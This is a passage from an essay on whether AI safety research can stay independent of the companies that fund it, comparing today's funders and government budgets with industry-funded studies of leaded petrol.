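Research is harder to keep independent of the companies whose products it studies. Robert Kehoe's laboratory depended on the lead industry for more than thirty years, and Patterson said oil companies withdrew their support when he blamed petrol. AI companies pay for part of the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project. OpenAI said its money would not influence how the Alignment Project chose its grants, and the British institute runs the selection. This arrangement is better than Kehoe's because the company doesn't choose the researchers.

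But much of the new money will come from the success of AI companies. The *AI safety funder bulletin* forecasts $250 million in 2026 from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. Resolution expects another wave of donations after Anthropic sells shares to the public. These donors, however sincere, could lose money if a grantee discovers a fault that stops a product from being sold.

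Having several funders gives some protection. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* presents FAR.AI's range of backers as a way to stay independent, while Resolution is starting with one. By the bulletin's estimates, Coefficient Giving supplied over 70 per cent of the money from the listed funders in 2025, so its judgement about which questions matter affects most of the field.

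Public money could balance this, if governments provided enough of it for long enough. The Public Health Service paid for one study of leaded petrol and then left the subject to the industry. Britain has published a four-year budget for its AI institute, while the American centre's funding still depends on what Congress decides each year.
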